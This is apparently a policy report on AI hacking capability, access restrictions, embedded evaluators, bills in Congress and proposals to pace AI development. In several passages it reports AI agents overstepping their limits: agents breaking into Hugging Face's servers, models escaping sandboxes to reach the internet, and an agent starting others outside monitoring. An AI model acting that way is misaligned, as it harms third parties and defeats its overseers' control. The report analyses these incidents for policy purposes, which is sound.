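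This helps somewhat, since it is harder to get a model to do something it never learned than something it was trained to refuse. But hacking depends largely on general skill at coding and reasoning, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can also train the model further on the missing material. AISI later found the model about as good at attacking networks as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the US government had barred foreigners from using in June.

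### How many months restriction buys

Every restriction on a closed model loses most of its value once anyone can download an equally capable one. AISI's July study found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was four months behind closed models on short hacking tasks and up to seven months behind on simulated networks. AISI trusts the four-month figure more because it has many more short tasks than networks. In October, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months. AISI's latest comparison implies a lag of about five months, based on the 148 days between the release of Mythos 5 on 9 June and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

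Open-weight models trail the best closed models by less in general ability than in hacking, where a reasonable estimate of the lag is five to seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in general ability on 3 December. The longer lag in hacking might be partly due to efforts like Moonshot's, or to refusals that limit what distillers can copy.

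For Mythos Preview, 211 days, or just under seven months, passed between the announcement of Glasswing and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The delay Glasswing actually achieved was shorter, because within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well in AISI's tests and was available to the public with safeguards. An attacker who could get round those safeguards no longer needed Mythos Preview. A company achieves little by restricting its own model if rivals release similar models with weaker protections.

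The value of a few months also depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. Suppose they need an average of five weeks (an illustrative figure) to find a particular flaw, and attackers can't start looking until an open-weight model catches up. The table shows the chance that defenders find the flaw and install the fix before then.

| Time to install a fix | 3-month lag | 5-month lag | 7-month lag |
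|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 81% | 96% | 99% |
| 120 days | 0% | 58% | 92% |
| One year | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stretching the lag from five months to seven helps an organisation that takes four months a great deal, but it does little for one that takes 30 days, which is nearly safe already. An organisation that takes a year gains nothing from any lag in the table.

### Schneier's objection and the replies

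In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Bruce Schneier argues that governments should stop trying to control access to AI because limited releases, export controls, refusals and research pauses are all futile. Most apply in only one country, and many do not affect models run on private computers. He says smaller open models with good harnesses can match the leading ones, so any American technical advantage would last only a few months. He wants the US government to promise not to ban models with strong security skills, because nobody can allow defence without also allowing attack.

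Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, concludes that restrictions meant to make people safer may be having the opposite effect. His best evidence is what happened to Hugging Face in July. While investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the company asked leading commercial models to analyse its logs. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own servers. The attacking agents had no such limits, because OpenAI had turned off their safeguards for the test.

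This is a strong argument against applying the same refusals to everyone. It is a weaker argument against identity checks, because an approved company in Hugging Face's position could have used a model with fewer refusals. But companies need to be approved before an emergency, because Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, and the July intruders needed less than 13 hours.

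The main reply to Schneier is that a head start of a few months is still useful. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before everyone has the same abilities. Schneier is right that the head start is temporary, but the 271 Firefox flaws that Mozilla repaired will stay repaired after attackers catch up.

The two sides disagree partly about how large the gap is. Schneier wrote that lots of models could have done what OpenAI's did and that Kimi K3 rivalled the American models. A joint British and American test that month found that Kimi K3 lagged behind them at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it achieved the most serious kind of exploit on none of 41 recent browser flaws, while the best closed models averaged about 20. By November its successor had matched the closed models of June but not those of November. The tests therefore suggest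 that the lag is real but short, and it might be shorter still for attackers with better harnesses than the testers used.

They also disagree about whether attackers or defenders benefit more when both have the same tools. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions of others. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. The repair figures from 2026 support Papadatos's view for hospitals and volunteer projects, and Delangue's for companies such as Mozilla that can fix and update their own software.

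Nobody has measured how much restriction hinders defenders, and doing so could settle much of the argument. Developers could publish how many requests from verified security staff they block and how long applicants wait. If most defenders can get what they need within days, restriction is clearly worthwhile while the lag lasts. If many end up like Hugging Face, Schneier's policy would be better, even though he overstated how close the open models were.

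### What a government has to settle

A government that relies on restriction needs to decide who counts as a defender. Developers mostly decide this now. Anthropic considers the laws where an applicant operates, the risk that someone will divert the model or compel access to it, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but acting on them could exclude a national police unit that investigates ransomware. Anthropic may also withdraw access at its sole discretion. A government could approve hospitals, utilities and emergency response teams in advance, require developers to serve them, and let anyone who is refused appeal.

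Foreign allies also need clearer rules on access. Glasswing reached organisations in more than 15 countries, but the June order, which came ten days after its expansion, made no exception for any of them. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that dependent countries run models on their own computers, pool resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models as a fallback. The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an American government that cuts off its allies pushes them towards its main rival. The American government could instead agree a list of allied organisations that keep their access unless it has evidence against a particular one. More people might then leak access, but excluding these organisations would leave flaws unrepaired in software that Americans also use.

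Finally, a restriction needs a condition for ending it. The June order had no publicly stated one, and it ended after a new filter, government tests and a set of promises that nobody had specified beforehand. Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a severity scale that scores a jailbreak zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in similar conditions. Governments could apply the same test to whole models. An order would lapse after six months, roughly the time open-weight models currently take to catch up, unless government testers showed that none had done so. Keeping the order after an open-weight model had caught up would mainly hold back defenders, since attackers could download that model.

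## Government powers over development inside AI companies

Restrictions on access take effect only when a developer offers a model to someone. The most serious incidents of 2026 happened while developers were still training or testing their models, so a government that checks models only at release would have missed them. To prevent similar incidents, it would need some say over what a company trains, how it runs its tests and how its own staff use the resulting models. Governments have few such powers so far, and the current proposals differ most in who would have to prove what.

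### Why a check at release comes too late

A frontier model can do damage long before its public release. During part of its training, it acts as an agent on practice tasks. Testers then measure its abilities, often with its safeguards off, and staff may use it for coding and research for months before customers can.

Under a voluntary arrangement, companies can submit models to the US government for testing up to 30 days before public release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, so the testing window would have opened in time only if OpenAI had planned the release for 25 June or earlier. Even then, the government would have been testing a model, while much of the fault lay in a package server. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the framework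 in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't check which models it covers.

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones and had trouble containing or controlling them in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Their views carry weight because they have seen the models, but a news report can't establish how common each view is.

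Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A law that applies only at release would encourage this, because the company could skip the check and still use the model for its own research. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The July break-in, which began in an internal test, supports this claim.

### What the laws and bills would allow

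The European Union and California already have laws on frontier models, and the White House has a voluntary accord with six companies. Members of Congress have put forward three serious bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Who judges | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU; lawyers dispute whether it covers earlier testing | European Commission | Access for evaluation, limits on sale, withdrawal, fines |
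| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developing a frontier model; serious incidents | State officials, using the company's reports | Fines, through a court |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Training or deploying a frontier model | The company, its auditor and its board | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (bill) | Developing one of the most advanced models | Independent organisations and a new Commerce Department regulator | A block on a dangerous model, but no binding federal safety standards |
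| MONITOR Act (bill) | Releasing an advanced model | Independent organisations and a new Commerce regulator | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Using a model internally or releasing it | Government evaluators inside the company, and the Commerce Secretary | A block on release, an emergency halt, limits on capability growth |

The EU has the strongest powers in force. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. For a company with sales of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, after both disclosed that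 their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

How far those investigations get may depend on a research exemption. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the tests that went wrong. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and these tests involved Hugging Face's production servers. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, a definition that fits an accident poorly.

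The Commission probably has a better case if the model was already on sale in Europe, because providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce risks from development as well as from use. The hardest legal case is an internal research model that no customer has used, which is also the kind that worries the employees Axios described. The threat of withdrawal from the market would not deter a developer that never meant to sell the model.

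California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that companies use internally. Large developers must send summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from these models to the state's emergency services office, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A court can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law gives officials some warning, but it doesn't let them block a model, and they have to rely on what the company chose to assess.

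### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) during training and deployment. Companies should also make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
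2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

Banks use a similar arrangement. The accord covers training, which most release rules leave out. Its second layer might have helped OpenAI in June, when the staff on call let a test continue despite an alert. But nobody outside the company can enforce it. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

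Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has since set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. An auditor that the company chooses and pays is still better than none, provided the company must show the findings to someone who can act on them.

### Three bills in Congress

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Its original July version set duties that varied with the developer's size, including risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill without the formal backing of her Republican partner, Jay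 Obernolte.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release. Hashim and colleagues see this as putting the Trump administration's existing practice into law, and the June order against Anthropic's models is consistent with that view. A statutory licence would at least have published criteria, which that order lacked. But a company could still use a model internally without a licence, because the requirement applies only to release.

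The SAFE AI Act goes furthest inside the company. Government evaluators would work on site and test models before internal or external use. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so a victim like Hugging Face could claim damages without being a customer. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a minimum level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

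The July break-in helps compare these designs, starting from the alert OpenAI received on 27 June. The MONITOR Act's licensing rule would have given no outsider a say, because nobody was releasing anything. SB 53 would have required a report by 12 July, the day before Hugging Face cut off the intruders, but only if the alert counted as a critical incident. Under the SAFE AI Act, an on-site evaluator could have learned of the alert that day and asked the Commerce Secretary for an emergency halt. This assumes the evaluator was watching the right system and understood it better than the staff on call did.

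Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply until 18 months after it became law, though the emergency powers would start almost at once. If hacking ability kept growing at the rate AISI measured up to early 2026, the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete would increase about 14-fold in that time. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. A regulator needs time to hire people and write standards, but Congress could make some duties apply sooner. Reporting incidents and letting evaluators into the building need much less preparation than a full set of safety standards.

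Congress has also changed its approach to state laws. A June draft would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were still proposing to override them in September, in return for a federal power to block unsafe models. None of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws.

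### Inspectors inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. An ordinary tester gets a finished model for a few days or weeks, while an embedded evaluator can also look at unreleased models, internal messages and records of past incidents, and can ask engineers why they ignored an alert.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

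METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, published on 20 October, shows how much an assessor can learn from unpublished material. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

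A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities is no longer reliable once the company trains a more capable model. Someone who read only Anthropic's public report would also have been more reassured than METR was after reading the rest. Both are good reasons to have evaluators inside the company all the time, not only when a report is due.

A company's right to redact an outside assessment can take away much of its benefit to the public. In November METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the public has METR's conclusion without much of the evidence for it. A law could solve this by requiring the full report to go to a regulator and the redacted one to the public.

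Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but its evaluators have less power. Bank examiners have a legal right to be there, and the agencies that employ them can issue orders. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and can only report what they find. They are freer than bank examiners to publish their findings, because American law keeps most bank examination findings secret.

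Legal authority has little effect if regulators don't use it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had found many of the bank's problems, but the Federal Reserve didn't make the bank fix them in time. A law on embedded evaluators should therefore set out what happens after a warning, including how long the company has to respond and who may stop the work if it doesn't.

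Six people can also read only a small fraction of the transcripts. If each read 100 every working day, together they would read about 150,000 in a year, or 0.03 per cent of the 481 million that Anthropic searched for escapes. They have to choose where to look or use AI tools to select transcripts, and METR has described its own tools as often unreliable. Evaluators could draw some records at random, so that neither the company nor a model selects them.

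*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, September 2026) calls for a law that would require independent monitors at every company. Such a law would cover the companies least likely to invite an evaluator, which are probably the ones that most need one.

### What a developer should have to show

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain made operators of offshore oil platforms submit safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its platform is safe, and the regulator looks for gaps in the explanation.

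In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI introduced safety cases for its models, along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. One safety case relied on the false assumption behind the September escape, that the model couldn't reach the live internet. If a safety case depends on such an assumption, the regulator should ask who tried to disprove it, how hard they tried and which model they used.

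*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several arguments a developer could make, including that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, and that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause one even if it could. None of these three arguments is well supported for the strongest models of late 2026. It is hard to argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe when it takes over a hardened network in every completed run. The year's escapes weakened the argument that controls would prevent one, at least when those controls are ordinary isolation. On trustworthiness, METR found that Anthropic's evidence could not rule out misalignment.

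The evidence a regulator needs depends on the decision. Before a training run, the model doesn't exist, so the regulator has to examine the environment where it will run and earlier models. The developer could show that its strongest existing model has tried and failed to break out of the sandboxes, that monitoring covers training, and that the weights will have protection suited to the model's likely capabilities. The regulator and developer could also agree on points at which training pauses for tests.

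A regulator would need different evidence for internal use, because an agent that works for staff may have access to passwords, source code and large amounts of computing power. The regulator would want a list of every system the agents can reach, and test results from the best available harness with the safeguards off, because a careless employee might use the model that way. Anthropic's August risk report described an agent that started other agents outside the company's monitoring, so the developer should show that its monitoring covers such agents. Tests should include tasks that have no permitted solution, because such tasks triggered several of the escapes.

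When deciding whether to allow a release, the regulator has to consider misuse by strangers, and the evidence is about refusals, filters and how quickly the developer can cut off a customer. These safeguards don't help much if the developer intends to publish the weights, so the regulator would have to judge the model as if it had none.

Who bears the burden of proof also matters a great deal. In October, METR judged that the risk was probably low but that the evidence could not confirm this. Work on such a model would continue if the government had to prove a serious and imminent danger before blocking it, but would stop if the developer had to prove safety. For routine decisions, a sensible compromise is to require developers to prove more as their models become capable of more damage.

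### Amodei's five principles

Amodei has made the most detailed proposals of any company head. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he published in June, proposed a system like the one for aircraft, in which qualified third parties would test large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or deter the deployment of models that posed an unacceptable risk.

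In November he extended this to work inside the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

1. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
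2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models. The government could block internal training and internal use as well as release, through a defined process.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

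Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and he argues that a company that follows the law should still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers the safety practices that Anthropic presents as an example badly inadequate. Unlike inspection, liability gives a company a reason to be careful with tests that no official has heard about. It works less well for the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a catastrophe.

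### Can companies help to write their own rules?

Anthropic's lobbying gives critics some reason for suspicion. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order. The court would weigh the harm that the order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

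Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves and let developers pay them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies were paid by the sellers of mortgage securities and gave top grades to many bad ones. Hashim still credits the draft with good provisions on company security and containment failures.

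Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's June proposals into bill text at policymakers' request and did not include everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) was unconvinced, because a draft a company gives lawmakers tends to become the starting point for negotiation. In an essay 45 days after the leak, Amodei asked for much more. It would be reasonable to judge Anthropic by the next bill text it supports.

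Terry (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei is again asking the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company. OpenAI lobbies too. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the company published its own blueprint for federal law the week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. A rule proposed by a company can still be good, particularly if it would burden that company. But companies shouldn't decide what counts as safe. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund made this its main request in a letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026). It asked that government set binding standards and that independent auditors examine models before both internal and external use.

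### Does the government know enough?

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. In aviation, the model for his June proposal, the US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A regulator that can't check an AI developer's safety case would have to delegate in the same way.

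Governments have some knowledge and resources that companies lack. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists access to classified intelligence, expertise in weapons of mass destruction and secure computing facilities. Britain's AISI has shown that a government can also hire people able to test frontier models, and the quality of its hardened test network surprised its own chief executive. Employing 200 such people at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, but finding the money would be easier than persuading them to leave or turn down the companies, and some of those who joined would probably go back.

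### Slow law and lost ground

By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House of Representatives, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of each chamber, and so many Republican votes, but the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor.

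A slow legislature should avoid writing technical details into law. Hashim criticises Anthropic's draft because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any change would need another act of Congress. A law that gives a regulator duties and lets it update the tests would stay current much longer. Even a narrow law could be useful sooner. For example, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to suspend their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

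The administration's main reason for holding back from regulation is competition. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the accord's launch, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Amodei would address the concern about competition by combining domestic rules with tighter controls on chips, remote computing and distillation, so that Chinese developers slow down too.

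Government reviews could reduce the lead over Chinese models, but the loss would be limited. In early December the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, was 93 days behind the leading closed models in general ability. If a developer had to wait 30 days before training a model, 30 before using it internally and 30 before releasing it, each model would appear 90 days later, which would use up almost the entire lead. The delay would not keep growing if the developer prepared its next model during the reviews, and reviewers could do much of their work while the company ran its own tests. The companies' internal models are also further ahead than their public ones. Reviewing most models for a few days, and only the few that raise serious concerns for longer, would cause far less delay than holding every model for 90 days.

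Officials could also abuse these powers. The June order reached Anthropic without a detailed explanation, and Trump's supporters had regularly targeted Amodei, so the company understandably wants a judge involved. But if the government has to win a court case before it can stop anything, it will be too slow for an escape that develops in hours. Congress could let the regulator issue an emergency order that takes effect at once and lapses after 14 days unless a court extends it. The regulator would have to give the company its reasons immediately, and the judge would consider both the danger of letting the work continue and the harm from stopping it.

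## Slowing development, alone or by agreement between states

Repairing software, guarding weights and passing laws all take time, and models keep improving in the meantime. If capability grows faster than protection, the remaining option is to slow capability growth. Developers may need roughly two years to reach SL5. In that time, the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete would grow about 35-fold at the rate AISI measured up to early 2026, or about sixfold at half that rate.

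So far, companies have slowed development by a few weeks at most. A delay of years would probably require an agreement between the United States and China. The two countries have agreed only to talk, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions.

### What the extra time would be for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face by a group of misaligned AI agents. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar group, equally misaligned but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his judgement, and nobody has tested such a group against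 defenders who were expecting it.

Amodei would use the time gained by a slowdown mainly for alignment research. When people first proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or attack anything. Studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

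A six-week delay is too short to install fixes in plants that rarely shut down, bring the SAFE AI Act into effect or replace chips to meet the SL5 draft. Each of these would take a year or more.

### What companies have done

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that they included Amodei, chief scientists and company co-founders. The signatories asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. These tools are meant to make a later slowdown possible, but the statement doesn't commit anyone to slowing down now.

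Critics called the statement virtue signalling and naive about China. They also suspected the companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors, and asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. But a developer that stops alone loses customers to those that carry on, and competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support for this reason.

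OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. In August, Axios reported a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them reached the internet. This second pause was closer to a temporary stop to fix a security problem than to a lasting slowdown, since work resumed once OpenAI had tightened its containment.

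Anthropic's delay is closer to pacing. On 30 November Amodei announced the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities.

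### Why six weeks may gain only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group models how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, and compares when AI reaches a milestone with and without a given policy. Because many inputs are uncertain, it uses a wide range of assumptions and reports the median.

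The estimate is so low because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its research continues. Staff and agents can keep looking for better training methods during the six weeks, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. Suppose the postponed model would have made research 6 per cent faster. Doing without it for 42 days would lose 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of progress. The 6 per cent is illustrative but happens to fit the group's result.

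This reasoning assumes that the postponed model is not itself the dangerous one. If it were, the delay would gain the full six weeks. Lifland also thinks the forecast is slightly too low.

Delays that apply to every new model have a larger effect. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests this proposal with the same forecasting model. Research slows each time a new model has to wait, so the total delay is longer than 60 days. But it is much shorter than 60 days multiplied by the number of new models, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

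*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check these disclosures. In the paper's example, a company that uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research would have to cut that share by more than three-quarters to meet a 15 per cent cap. The company could use the freed chips to serve customers or study safety, so it would lose less money than if it switched them off.

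| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
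| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent cap on capabilities research | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates all depend on the AI Futures Project's view of how AI research works, so they don't confirm one another. Their order is more believable than the exact numbers, because a measure that slows research every day should gain more time than one that delays a single product. The cap would be harder to audit, though, because companies would have a reason to label capabilities research as something else. For example, a model that serves customers also produces data for training the next one.

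Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture progress made outside pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover add that developers could game the limit, because a model that never used the letter Z would have high perplexity but could still be very capable. They still think such a limit would be better than nothing (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

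A regulator could instead slow development by blocking each model until its developer shows that it is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Westover also argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors under commercial pressure would end up approving weak cases. These are good reasons to combine such reviews with a general limit on the pace of development. The reviews would still be needed, because a general limit does nothing about a particular model that is already dangerous.

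### Pace, pause or halt

People who want to slow AI down disagree about how much. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz cites Daniel Eth's distinction between a pause, which would actively slow development, and pacing, which would only avoid drastically accelerating it.

Amodei wants to control the pace of AI development but considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever changed its mind about safety. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Companies let evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and a limit on the speed of development, and democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

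The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. According to Lifland, this would buy time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. The group believes that making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years, far longer than the American lead.

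In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call for governments to stop all progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The halt would end after alignment researchers had built a record of success over several years and governments had dealt with other dangers, such as misuse and extreme concentrations of power. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the halt.

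Critics of a pause argue that it would be unworkable, harmful or both. Schneier lists research pauses among the controls he considers futile. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A delay would also postpone medical advances. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

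A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. If it stopped only the largest training runs, chips and training methods would keep improving, and the first run after the pause could be a much bigger step than usual, leaving people less time to adjust. This objection is strong against short pauses that let research continue, but weaker against the AI Futures Project's pause, which would cover research too.

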